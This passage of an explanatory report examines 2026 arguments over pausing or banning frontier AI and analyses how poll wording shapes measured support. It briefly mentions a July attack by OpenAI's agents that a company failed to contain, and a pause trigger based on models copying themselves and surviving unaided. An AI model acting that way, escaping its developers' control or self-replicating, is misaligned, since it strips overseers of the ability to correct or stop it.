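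Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, not values. People who expected alignment to go well opposed a pause, and most of the pessimists seemed open to evidence that a particular system was safe. This is encouraging, but it describes at most a few dozen people who had chosen to take part, most of whom posted their own case without answering anyone else's.

### A conditional pause without a mass campaign

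The anonymous researcher wanted regulators to halt a company's progress when its model failed a standard test. One possible trigger was a model that could, with 80 per cent reliability, do 80 per cent of the tasks involved in copying itself and surviving unaided. The company could continue once it had shown that the danger would not arise.

One researcher expected a conditional pause to attract more support than an immediate halt, because no company would have to stop anything it was already doing. Safety researchers would also have stronger models to study. The will to stop should grow as evidence of danger accumulated, so a later pause might last longer. The researcher conceded that an unconditional pause is harder for companies to game and easier to explain, which matters because a public campaign gets "about five words".

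A contributor who favoured a blanket limit on very large models replied that treaties take years to negotiate, so waiting for a failed test could mean acting too late. The contributor added that nobody could write a clear test for "too dangerous". The researcher answered that a ban on anything "more powerful than GPT-4" was also a test for danger, but a cruder one.

The researcher also opposed mass campaigning for a pause. They argued that the public would demand an unconditional pause and that laboratories would switch to safety work that looked good, while the most useful work is technical and hard to explain. In the worst case, public relations and compliance staff would replace the safety teams. This argument depends on the researcher's belief that the best alignment work happens inside the leading laboratories. Someone who trusts the laboratories less would see less risk in pressuring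 them.

Events have partly supported the prediction that evidence would increase the will to stop. Amodei changed his mind about slowing down after the July attack by OpenAI's agents, but Trump did not. The evidence is more ambiguous for the prediction that companies will look better than they act. Charlie Bullock of the policy group LawAI, quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), praised Amodei's second essay but noted that Anthropic had supported only one federal bill. The bill, an industry draft, would override some state laws and let the government block a dangerous model only when catastrophic harm was imminent. Bullock's complaint fits the prediction, but it doesn't show that campaigning made anyone's safety work worse. To test that, researchers would have to compare how laboratories spent their safety budgets before and after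 the pressure began.

Detailed demands may be even easier to meet in appearance only. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project wrote that Amodei's plan could produce "safety-washing", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval, because nobody can reliably determine what a model will be able to do. But the same can happen to a ban, as the changing definition in the Sanders–Casar bill shows. Once a two-word slogan becomes a bill, companies can lobby over every clause.

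### Red lines and green lines

Supporters and opponents also argue from different assumptions about who would pause. In *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a comic dialogue Scott Alexander published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in March 2026, a supporter proposes that America and China negotiate a pause that each could verify. The opponent replies that America cannot stop alone. The supporter asks whether the real worry is that China would refuse or cheat, or that people would lose the benefits of AI or their existing chatbots, but each time the opponent accuses the supporter of wanting a unilateral pause.

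One of the supporter's speeches contains a serious proposal. America and China would first build the means to monitor a pause. They would agree on a red line, which would start the pause when someone crossed it, and on green lines, the methods of control they would need to see before development resumed. Unlike most pause proposals, this one at least includes a way to end the pause. But Alexander doesn't say where the lines should be, and the two governments would still need to agree on who judges whether a method of control works.

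Alexander sympathises with the supporter and wrote both parts, so the dialogue does not show how often real opponents argue this way. Readers can check its claim that almost nobody wants a unilateral pause. Alexander quotes PauseAI, Krueger and Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of a pause, and all three ask for an international one.

A plan from December is almost an exception. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends pausing AI research and development as soon as possible to buy time and show China that America is serious, then trying hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume as slowly as possible without losing. America might therefore stop before China had agreed to anything, as Alexander's opponent fears, but the stop would be temporary.

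Lifland's plan depends on how China would read the signal. *We're Not Ready* also expects, with "very low confidence", that a moratorium would signal seriousness abroad. It predicts that a pause would do harm if it rested on executive orders the next president might cancel, was enforced patchily, and did not affect hardware or algorithms. China's hostile reply to Amodei's September essay is discouraging, but Amodei wanted to keep the American lead, whereas a country that stopped first would be risking its lead.

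### Good policy, bad politics

A pause could be good policy and still be a bad thing to campaign for. In *Press Play To Continue*, Anton Leicht, who works on international AI policy, says he thinks a pause is bad policy, but he also argues that even people who care only about preventing catastrophe should oppose it. He was responding to a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to halt the construction of data centres.

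Leicht expects the pause to appeal mainly to the populist left and right, and doubts that such a coalition can win 60 votes in the Senate. Moderates could condemn the pause to show they were not against technology. If the coalition did win, people worried about jobs, electricity or the power of large companies would outnumber those worried about extinction and would settle the details. Politicians facing an election would pass a domestic halt and leave the treaty for later. Chips, money and researchers would then move to countries where American voters have no influence.

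*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* (2026) replies that Leicht's argument assumes a political climate that is already changing. It predicts that the national security establishment would oppose a unilateral pause, and that the president would veto one or seek an international agreement instead. It also asks what Leicht would do if the audits he prefers found a system too dangerous. Leicht answered in the comments that the prediction about the security establishment was very specific, because officials would have to be strong enough to delay a popular law for months or years but unable or unwilling to kill it.

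Events since then partly support each of them. The November votes on data centres were mainly about local complaints and involved no treaty, which is close to what Leicht predicted. But Sanders's later bill with Casar targeted superintelligence itself and included work towards an international ban, so people worried about extinction did influence the details. Congress has passed neither bill, and Leicht's prediction was about what could pass.

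They also disagree about the radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a milder one look reasonable. Supporters cite Extinction Rebellion, which demanded that Britain reach net-zero emissions by 2025 while the milder target of 2050 became mainstream. This does not prove the protests caused the change. Leicht accepts that the effect works in climate politics but sees no sympathetic moderates in AI who could benefit. Senators Mark Warner and John Fetterman had rejected the data-centre bill outright, in terms such as "idiocy", and offered no milder version.

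Amodei offered a moderate alternative when he called for pacing in September. Radical flank theory predicts such an offer, though Leicht had said that no moderate existed to make one. But Amodei did not cite pressure from campaigners as a reason, and he might have written the same essay if nobody had ever demanded a pause. Finding out would require comparing people's opinions of pacing after they hear a demand for a total stop with their opinions when they hear about pacing alone.

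### A ban or a slower pace

Andrea Miotti, who runs ControlAI, argues in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* (2026) that slowing the path to superintelligence does nothing about the threat of extinction, and that only a worldwide ban can prevent it. Countries that adopted the ban would use their control over advanced chips and "credible deterrence" to stop anyone else from building superintelligence.

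Miotti defines superintelligence as swarms of autonomous systems that could outcompete humanity and "which no human can control". The conclusion almost follows from that definition, because a delay would only change when people lost control. The real disagreement is over whether AI far above human ability must be uncontrollable. Persuasion's *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026) supplies the missing premise that capabilities are growing much faster than the understanding needed to control them, and that no technical solution is in sight.

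Amodei did not reply to Miotti directly, but he rejects this premise. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, and that an extra year or two of alignment work could reduce it greatly. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compares the situation to a car racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough, while Amodei compares it to a treacherous stretch of a journey that a careful driver can get through by slowing down.

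We can illustrate what each side has to establish with invented numbers. Suppose that companies will build superintelligence unless a ban stops them, and that researchers have a 20 per cent chance of learning to control it first. If pacing raises that chance to 40 per cent, the risk of an uncontrolled superintelligence falls from 80 to 60 per cent. That is an improvement, though many people would still find a 60 per cent risk intolerable. Miotti's "nothing" is correct only if the extra time leaves the chance at 20 per cent. A ban that collapsed would leave the risk at 80 per cent, so in this example a ban beats pacing if it has more than a 25 per cent chance of holding.

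Nobody can measure either chance. The July attack shows that a leading company failed to contain its current models, but not whether two years of research would solve the problem. Lifland thinks solving it would take many years, far longer than America's lead over China, so even a slowdown would need an international agreement. Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts, without arguing for it, that careful work can make the risk very small.

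One older objection to stopping has weakened. In 2023 Belrose argued in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* that alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable, so halting one might halt the other. Amodei now calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into building AI well. If so, researchers could learn a great deal from existing models during a pause. Amodei's case against a pause then depends more on his other reasons, namely the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states would take the lead. TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development* (2026) reports that he raised the idea of a global pause but thought an agreement "unlikely".

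Miotti's evidence that a ban is achievable is mostly about political support. Alex Sobel, a British MP, introduced a bill to prohibit superintelligence on 8 September 2026. Later that month, over 70 parliamentarians asked the prime minister to adopt it, three days after the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone. These events suggest that the idea can spread quickly among politicians, but they provide little evidence about whether governments could enforce a ban in countries that refused it.

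*Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) also urges governments not to wait for another warning shot. Alexander's supporter was more patient and hoped to have a framework ready in case a warning made both governments more willing. The American government's main response to the July attack was a voluntary accord. This is a reason to doubt both that the next warning will trigger a pause by itself and that, as Miotti believes, governments will move very quickly once they understand the risk.

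## What polls find, and how the answer options change it

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the share who want companies to stop was 12 per cent in one September poll and 30 per cent in another. In a third autumn poll, which offered only a pause or continued development, about half chose the pause. Campaigners who say governments could enact a pause or a ban often add that the public already wants one. Public Citizen (2026), an American consumer group that favours strict rules, wrote in an April memo that voters in both parties "overwhelmingly oppose AI's development and deployment", which is a broader claim than the autumn polls support.

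### Four answers, with and without a condition

CBS News and the polling firm YouGov asked American adults what AI companies should do about the speed of development, and Quinnipiac University asked a similar question a week later. Both polls offered four answers, from stopping to speeding up. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) reprints the questions and results.

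| | CBS News/YouGov | Quinnipiac |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | 16–18 September 2026 | 24–27 September 2026 |
| Sample | 2,051 US adults | 1,202 US adults |
| Margin of error | ±2.5 points | ±3.5 points |
| Subject of the question | "A.I. research and development" | "Powerful AI systems" |
| Condition attached to "stop" and "slow down" | None | "Until their safety can be evaluated" |
| Stop | 12% | 30% |
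| Slow down | 43% | 47% |
| Keep the current pace | 37% | 14% |
| Go faster | 7% | 5% |

The wording probably explains much of these gaps, which are far larger than the margin of error (the allowance for a sample differing from the population by chance). CBS asked about AI research in general and did not mention starting again, so "stop" could mean giving up AI for good, including its use in medicine. Quinnipiac asked only about powerful systems and described a pause that would end once someone could evaluate their safety, which a person who likes AI could easily choose. Quinnipiac's wording also made the current pace less attractive, because only the answers "stop" and "slow down" mentioned safety.

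The two firms also polled nearly a week apart, with news coming out in between, and drew different samples. To find out how much the condition mattered, a pollster would have to change only that phrase, as some experiments do.

Neither question specified who would evaluate safety or which systems counted as powerful. Someone who had in mind a three-week inspection could choose Quinnipiac's "stop", and so could Krueger, who wants an indefinite international moratorium.

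Journalists often add answers together, which can bring back the yes-or-no framing that the pollster avoided. Hendrix combines "stop" and "slow down" and gets 55 per cent in the CBS poll and 77 per cent in Quinnipiac's. Someone who combined "slow down" with the two faster answers could just as accurately report that 87 per cent in the first poll and 66 per cent in the second did not choose to stop. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* avoids the problem by reporting that Americans want to slow development but not stop it.

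### If "slow down" were not an answer

Suppose a pollster had offered the same people only "pause" and "continue". If everyone who chose "stop" picked "pause", and everyone who chose the current pace or a faster one picked "continue", the result would depend entirely on how the "slow down" group split.

In the CBS poll, 12 per cent chose "pause", 44 per cent "continue" and 43 per cent "slow down". If the "slow down" group had to choose between the other two options, the two sides would tie if about 87 per cent of that group chose "pause" (12 + 43*x* = 44 + 43(1 − *x*), where *x* is the share choosing "pause"). In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 per cent chose "pause", 19 per cent "continue" and 47 per cent "slow down", so the two sides would tie if only about 38 per cent of the "slow down" group chose "pause" (30 + 47*x* = 19 + 47(1 − *x*)).

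| Share of the "slow down" group choosing "pause" | CBS: pause to continue | Quinnipiac: pause to continue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12 to 87 | 30 to 66 |
| Half | 33.5 to 65.5 | 53.5 to 42.5 |
| Three-quarters | 44 to 55 | 65 to 31 |
| All | 55 to 44 | 77 to 19 |

Similar shares of respondents asked for a slowdown in the two polls, 43 per cent in CBS's and 47 per cent in Quinnipiac's. If those respondents split evenly between "continue" and "pause", "continue" would win by 32 points in the CBS poll and "pause" would win by 11 in the Quinnipiac poll, so a newspaper could report opposite verdicts.

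Nobody measured how the "slow down" group would split, and the assumptions are questionable. Some people who accept the current pace might also accept a short pause. The two "slow down" groups probably differ too. People who wanted a temporary halt may have chosen "slow down" in the CBS poll because "stop" sounded permanent, which would make CBS's group more inclined towards a pause than Quinnipiac's. Support would also depend on the terms of the pause, since someone who wants slower progress might accept six months without training but not an indefinite halt.

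If people could also answer "don't know", the result would depend on the "slow down" group's margin between "pause" and "continue". For a tie, CBS's group would have to favour "pause" by 74 points, while Quinnipiac's would have to favour "continue" by 23 points.

### Polls that offered two answers

A poll for the news outlet Politico did offer two answers, though to different people. Public First, a British research firm, questioned more than 2,000 adults in each of six countries on 13–15 September 2026. The firm is not affiliated with Public First Action, an American political group (GZERO Media, 2026). Between 45 and 51 per cent in each country agreed that AI was already good enough and that developers should pause further work to reduce the risks. Between 31 and 40 per cent wanted development to continue to gain significant benefits. Support for a pause was highest in Britain and lowest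 in Germany.

These answers combined a policy with a reason for it. Someone content with today's chatbots might choose the pause without being much afraid of AI. Someone else might want a pause but dislike the suggestion that AI is already good enough.

In Public First's poll, more Americans chose the pause than chose to continue. For CBS's figures from the same week to match that result, the people who answered "slow down" would have to overwhelmingly favor a pause over continuing. They might, but Public First's wording may also have led some people to choose the pause who would have told CBS to keep the current pace.

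Two translations of Politico's story describe the result differently. In Greece, To Pontiki's *Η ανησυχία για την AI εξαπλώνεται σε όλο τον κόσμο* (2026) reports that pluralities wanted a pause, meaning that more people chose it than any other answer. In Romania, Digi24 reports a majority. The Greek version is more accurate, since even the British figure was only 51 per cent and the German figure was 45 per cent.

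Other two-way questions have asked about caution instead of a pause, and caution wins much more easily. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid progress that would keep America ahead of countries like China. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* describes a 2025 survey in which 77 per cent wanted companies to get AI right even if that took longer, and 23 per cent wanted rapid advances. A two-way question therefore doesn't always produce a close result or a majority for stopping. Few people object to care, and even Zuckerberg, who opposes an industry-wide slowdown, could choose the careful answer.

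In a poll that ended on 20 September, Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos asked 1,277 American adults whether slowing AI development would be good or bad. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 55 per cent said good, 13 per cent said bad, and the rest were unsure or did not answer. CBS also found 55 per cent in favour of stopping or slowing development, but 44 per cent of its respondents chose the current pace or a faster one. Some of those 44 per cent may not have minded a slowdown much and chosen the current pace because it was the option closest to having no view.

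### Support for several policies at once

A pollster can also describe one policy and ask whether people support it. In the summer of 2025, the polling firm Verasight told 1,509 American adults that some experts had proposed a temporary pause on AI that could outperform humans at most tasks, until stronger regulations were in place. Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67 per cent in favour, 16 per cent opposed and 17 per cent unsure. The question mentioned experts who supported a pause but none who opposed it, and it offered no other policy to compare it with.

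People who support a pause may also support other policies. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a superintelligence ban, found that nearly three-quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it is safe. If the same people answered both questions, more than a third must have supported both policies. Campaigners for either policy could count these people as supporters, but the results don't show which policy they would choose if they could have only one.

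The AI Policy Institute, an American non-profit, compared three policies in pairs in a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely voters. It recruited respondents through online panels that people choose to join, and the margin of error was ±4.2 points. The institute published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026).

| Choice | Result | Not sure |
|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% to 8% | 14% |
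| Mandatory standards or a ban | 66% to 21% | 13% |
| A ban or no regulation | 63% to 17% | 20% |

The "ban" covered systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, so it amounted to a pause. Respondents preferred it to no regulation by a wide margin, but they also preferred mandatory standards to it by a wide margin. A politician who saw only the comparison with no regulation might conclude that voters wanted to halt frontier training, when most of the same sample preferred a policy that would let it continue under rules.

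The institute found the same pattern with data centres. A local ban won by 57 to 21 per cent when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, but lost by 38 to 47 when the data centre's AI would be subject to safety requirements and other guardrails. The wording of the ban was identical in both questions, so support for it fell 19 points because the alternative changed.

The institute described its preferred option more attractively, which weakens these comparisons. It said the standards would prevent people from using AI to make biological weapons and stop AI from evading human control, while the no-regulation option left all responsibility for illegal acts with users. An opponent of regulation would have written a better case for that option, perhaps citing new medicines and the cost of rules to small companies. The margins might then have been smaller, though a 70-point lead would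 be hard to eliminate.

A single statement with no alternative drew even more support. In the same survey, 82 per cent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it, and only 8 per cent disagreed. Just 21 per cent preferred the pause to mandatory standards, although the statement sounds close to a superintelligence ban. The answers can be consistent, since today's systems could improve a great deal before they were smarter than humans. But quoting only the 82 per cent would overstate how many people want to stop frontier training now.

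### The institute's earlier polls

The AI Policy Institute has reported this preference for a middle course since 2023. It has an interest in that result because, according to TIME, it advocates "a more cautious path" in AI development. YouGov polled 1,001 voters for the institute in 2023 and found that 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down and 8 per cent wanted to speed it up, according to Vox.

In June 2024 the institute interviewed another 1,040 Americans. Half wanted the United States to use its lead to prevent any country from building a powerful AI system, by enforcing safety restrictions and testing. Another 23 per cent wanted it to build powerful AI as fast as possible and gain a decisive advantage over China. Daniel Colson, the institute's director, told TIME that voters did not see stopping AI as an option but thought it risky to give industry free rein, "so there's the desire for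 some third way".

Colson's remark matches what CBS found two years later, and CBS has no obvious stake in the result. Social Europe's *Europeans are more pragmatic about AI than their prophets* also reports a demand for "rules, not bans" in nine countries. But a "third way" could mean a compute cap, which would slow development, or mandatory testing, which might not. Colson described his third way as development with guardrails, so support for it is weak evidence that voters want Amodei's speed limits.

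### Whether AI is moving too fast

Two other autumn polls asked about the speed of AI development but not what anyone should do about it. The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 per cent thought development was too fast and 8 per cent thought it was too slow. YouGov asked 1,381 registered voters a similar question for the magazine The Economist on 2–5 October, and 71 per cent answered "too quickly", 21 per cent "about the right pace" and 1 per cent "too slowly".

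People can agree that AI is developing "too fast" for reasons that have little to do with frontier training. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* quotes Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver whose main worry is that self-driving trucks will take his job. A pause in frontier training might not help him. Job retraining or limits on driverless trucks, neither of which would slow model training, might help him more.

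### Party differences

Hendrix gives party figures for four of the 2026 polls. Quinnipiac did not publish any for its question on stopping and slowing.

| Poll | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Gap between the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, January: "too quickly" | 64% | 60% | 54% | 10 points |
| CBS/YouGov, September: "stop" or "slow down" | 68% | 58% | 41% | 27 points |
| AP-NORC, September: "too fast" | 76% | Those leaning to a party counted with it | 54% | 22 points |
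| Economist/YouGov, October: "too quickly" | 82% | 74% | 59% | 23 points |

Polarisation can mean that two groups hold opposite views, or that they are moving further apart. In the polls on whether AI is moving too fast, majorities in both parties said yes, so those polls do not show opposite views. The CBS poll comes closer, since most Democrats wanted companies to stop or slow down and most Republicans wanted the current pace or a faster one. Some Republicans apparently think AI is moving too fast but don't want companies to slow it, perhaps because they worry more about China.

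The Politico poll supports that explanation. Digi24 reports that 44 per cent of Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause and 40 per cent favoured continuing. Nearly half of these Trump voters thought the United States should not fall behind other countries, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In Canada and Britain, 53 per cent accepted falling behind for the sake of safety. Opinion in Canada and Europe mostly did not follow party lines.

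The parties differ much less over safety rules. In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, 82 per cent of Democrats and 77 per cent of Republicans preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, and the parties were one point apart on not building smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. The institute also found that 55 per cent of Democrats and 49 per cent of Republicans supported coordinating standards with allies.

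Fox News found a much clearer partisan division when it asked in May whether America should coordinate AI regulation with other countries or act independently. Six in ten Democrats chose coordination and six in ten Republicans chose independence, according to its article *Pope Leo XIV warns Silicon Valley about artificial intelligence regulation*. This is a problem for campaigners, most of whom want an international pause, because Republicans who favor caution may still dislike a treaty.

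The gap may have widened during 2026. It was 10 points in January and more than 20 in each autumn poll, after Trump had rejected a slowdown and Democrats had begun to attack him for it. People often adopt the views of politicians they trust, so a wider gap would not be surprising. But the January question was about the *use* of AI and came from a different pollster, which could account for part of the change.

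In 2024, when a Democrat was president, the AI Policy Institute found that 75 per cent of Democrats and the same share of Republicans would rather take a careful, controlled approach than be first. In an earlier poll by the institute, 80 per cent of Republicans and 75 per cent of Democrats wanted to prevent AI from quickly reaching superhuman abilities. These questions differ from the 2026 ones, so the best test would be to compare Republicans' and Democrats' answers to one unchanged question before and after Trump's statements in September.

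AP-NORC found that 23 per cent of adults trusted the Democrats more on AI, 21 per cent the Republicans, and 39 per cent neither. Many voters therefore have no party they would readily follow into a "pause" or "continue" camp. Some British evidence also suggests that two camps would describe public opinion poorly. Stone's *UK AI Compass Report*, which drew on a survey of 2,911 adults and five focus groups, identified at least six distinct ways of thinking about AI.

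### Whether demand for a slowdown has grown

In the 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, 72 per cent wanted to slow AI down. This figure can't be soundly compared with CBS's 55 per cent or Quinnipiac's 77 per cent, because the questions differ. The first comparison would suggest that support fell by 17 points in three years, and the second that it rose by five. Brookings' *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* calls for governments and researchers to fund surveys that follow opinion over time, which it says are lacking.

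A few pollsters have repeated their questions. In May 2026, The Economist and YouGov found 71 per cent saying that AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026), and they found the same share in October. The attack by OpenAI's agents and Amodei's call for pacing both came between the two polls. These events may have changed few minds, or they may have affected people who already thought AI was moving too fast. Democrats could also have become more worried and Republicans less so, leaving the total unchanged.

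Quinnipiac has asked whether AI will do more harm than good in people's daily lives. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent expected more harm in March 2026, up 11 points from April 2025. By September the figure was 53 per cent, according to Elbalad News' *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*. Opinion of AI apparently worsened and then levelled off. Demand for a pause may not have risen by the same amount, since a person can expect harm from AI and still prefer to regulate how companies use it.

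### Intensity, knowledge and trade-offs

Each respondent counts equally in these percentages, whether they would change their vote over AI or had never thought about it before. After the November election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked what had driven people's votes, and AI came last, at 1 per cent (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters.

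The question format could explain most of the difference. Voters who may name only one main reason will usually choose the cost of living or a war over AI. If they rate several issues separately, millions can rate AI as important even if none of them would put it first. Some of the difference may also come from asking about data centres instead of AI. A member of Congress who voted against a pause would probably lose fewer votes than the headline percentages imply.

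Respondents' knowledge of AI also varies. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute in the United States, told Politico that the results fitted a familiar pattern of panic about new technology. He noted that in every country except Spain, at least a third of respondents had rarely or never used AI, and predicted that their fear would fade with experience. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans used AI more over the year to March 2026 while their views of it soured. This counts against Chilson's prediction so far, though it doesn't prove that experience makes people more hostile, since news about jobs or accidents could have changed their minds.

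People can also follow the news without understanding a proposal. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed reports that companies were calling for a slowdown, but some of them could still have believed that a pause would switch off ChatGPT. Pollsters could ask what respondents expect to remain available during a pause, then compare the answers of those who understood the proposal with the rest.

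Many people also want two things that might conflict under a pause. Elbalad News reports that 69 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents thought it important for America to keep competing with China on AI. Since 77 per cent wanted companies to stop or slow down, at least 46 per cent must have wanted both. They could have both if China slowed down too, but if it refused, they would have to give up one. The AI Policy Institute tried to make people face such choices by attaching the strongest objection to many of its options. But reading a one-sentence objection is much less than hearing an opponent's case and having time to question it, so these polls don't show how many people would change their answers after a proper discussion.

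## What experiments show about question wording and framing

In April 2023 YouGov asked Americans the same question about a six-month pause in two polls. It told them about the Future of Life Institute's letter and the "profound risks to society and humanity" that its signatories feared, then asked whether they would support a pause on some kinds of AI development. Support was 69 per cent in the first poll and 61 per cent in the second. The wording was identical, so something else caused the drop. YouGov ran the first poll while the letter was still news, and in the second it asked about various ways humanity might end before mentioning a pause. That summer, Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues used the same wording and found 69 per cent support (*Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds*, 2024).

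If polls with the same wording can differ by eight points, comparing polls with different wording reveals little about the effect of the wording. Researchers therefore split one sample at random and give each group a different version of the question. The groups otherwise differ only by chance, so a large gap between their answers must come from the wording.

### Forbidding, agreeing and choosing the middle

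In a classic example from 1941, Donald Rugg reported on polling that asked comparable groups of Americans about public speeches against democracy. In one group, 46 per cent said the country should forbid such speeches, while in another, 62 per cent said the country should not allow them. Not allowing a speech is the same as forbidding it, but "forbid" sounds harsher. The sociologists Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in the 1970s and still found a gap, as they report in *Questions and Answers in Attitude Surveys* (1981).

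Campaigners against superintelligence use harsher words, asking for a "ban" or a "prohibition". In June 2026, 82 per cent of respondents agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement that companies "should not build" smarter-than-human AI until they can control it. Some of them might not have agreed if the institute had called the same policy a ban. Rugg's result makes this likely, but we can't use it to estimate how many, because the size of the effect varies by topic.

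The institute's statement may also have had an advantage because people could simply agree with it. Schuman and Presser asked some respondents whether they agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions are, and asked others whether they agreed with the reverse. About 60 per cent of the first group agreed that individuals are more to blame, and about 57 per cent of the second agreed that social conditions are. If the wording had made no difference, the two figures would have added up to no more than about 100. Some people apparently agree with whatever they read, perhaps out of politeness or because disagreeing takes more thought.

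The same thing seems to happen with AI. In 2023 the Sentience Institute, an American research group, asked 1,099 US adults about AI policy. According to *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, 71 per cent agreed that they supported government regulation that slows AI down, and 37 per cent agreed that they opposed it. The same people saw both statements, so at least 8 per cent or so must have agreed with both. The figure is rough because the percentages exclude people with no opinion, as Pauketat, Bullock and Anthis (2023) explain in *Public Opinion on AI Safety*. This wasn't a randomised test, and some respondents may have misread "oppose".

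A researcher who suspects this problem can ask the question both ways and average the results. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) reverses the answers to the "oppose" statement and combines them with the answers to two "support" statements. For the two figures above, the average is (71 + 63) ÷ 2, or 67 per cent, so measured support for slowing AI down would be slightly lower but still a large majority.

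Schuman and Presser also tested the effect of offering a middle answer. Doing so usually raised the share of people choosing it by 10 to 20 percentage points. These people came from both sides roughly in proportion to each side's size, so the balance between the sides hardly changed.

That finding suggests one way to guess how the people who chose "slow down" in the autumn 2026 polls would have split between "pause" and "continue". If they had divided in the same proportions as everyone else, continuing would have won by about 78 to 21 in the CBS poll, and a pause would have won by about 59 to 37 in Quinnipiac's. But the middle answers in the older experiments mostly meant leaving things as they were. Someone who answers "slow down" has rejected the current pace, so the real split would probably favour a pause more than these estimates do.

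Rethink Priorities' *New surveys find that most Americans support AI regulation* (2023) reports that 51 per cent of 2,444 adults supported a pause, 25 per cent opposed it and 20 per cent were neutral. Support was lower than in YouGov's polls, which had no neutral answer, but opposition was slightly higher. So here too the neutral answer may have drawn mainly on weak supporters and people who were unsure. AI Impacts notes in its list of 2023 polls that Rethink's respondents had also read messages for and against a pause, which could account for some of the difference.

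### How people add up mixed evidence

People also tend to reduce evidence to two categories before a pollster asks them anything. In *The Binary Bias*, Fisher and Keil (2018) studied this habit in experiments with 1,851 people. In one experiment, 605 people each read 17 claims about how two things were related. One claim might be that a new medicine made hunger twice as likely, and another that it made hunger four times less likely. Participants then rated the evidence as a whole.

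Participants' ratings followed what Fisher and Keil call the imbalance score, which is the number of claims on one side minus the number on the other. The score ignores how strong each claim is, although a careful reader would give a fourfold effect more weight than a twofold one. The claim participants read first also influenced them. The Association for Psychological Science's *Binary Bias Distorts How We Integrate Information* reports the same pattern with bar charts, pie charts and dot plots. JD Supra's *Understand the Binary Bias* describes another test, in which people saw data sets with the same average. Their estimates of that average shifted depending on whether more of the points lay at the top or at the bottom.

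Suppose two polls on a pause find supporters ahead by 30 and 25 points, and three find opponents ahead by 2, 3 and 4 points. Supporters lead by about 9 points on average, but the imbalance score is 2 − 3 = −1, so a reader who only counts the polls on each side will think the public leans slightly against a pause.

Fisher and Keil found that the bias also affects how people use data in public-policy decisions. But their participants judged amounts along a scale with a clear midpoint. Proposals for frontier training differ in several ways at once, so they don't fit on one such scale. The experiments make it plausible that people would still sort these proposals into "for" and "against", but they did not test this.

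### Restating a fact and raising a different one

Researchers use "framing" for two different things. One is equivalence framing, which means restating the same facts in other words, as Rugg's question did. In the best-known example, published by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in 1981, a disease threatens 600 people, and participants choose between a programme with a certain result and a gamble that is equally good on average. When told that the certain programme would save 200 people, 72 per cent chose it, but only 22 per cent of another group chose it when told that 400 people would die, although the outcome was identical.

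Emphasis framing draws attention to a different consideration, such as extinction, jobs or competition with China. Someone who turns against a pause after reading that China might overtake America may have learned or remembered something relevant, so their change of mind need not be a mistake, whereas it is hard to defend preferring "200 saved" to "400 dead".

Rewording a question does not always change the answers. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when AI would be able to feel or perceive anything. Some gave a probability for each of several years, and others gave the year by which the probability would reach a certain level, such as 50 per cent. The median forecasts from the two versions did not differ significantly, even though people asked for a year could not answer "never".

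Most emphasis experiments show each person a single argument, but in a public debate people hear at least two. The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman tested the effect of competing arguments in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007). In one experiment, about a plan to limit a city's growth, they had people rate how persuasive various arguments were, then gave other participants different combinations. Protecting open space was a strong argument for the plan, and its economic cost was a strong argument against. Each moved opinion when people read it alone, but people who read both held views close to those of people who had read neither. When people read a strong argument and an opposing weak one, their opinions moved toward the strong one, and repeating the weak one did little to change that.

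### Randomised tests of support for a pause

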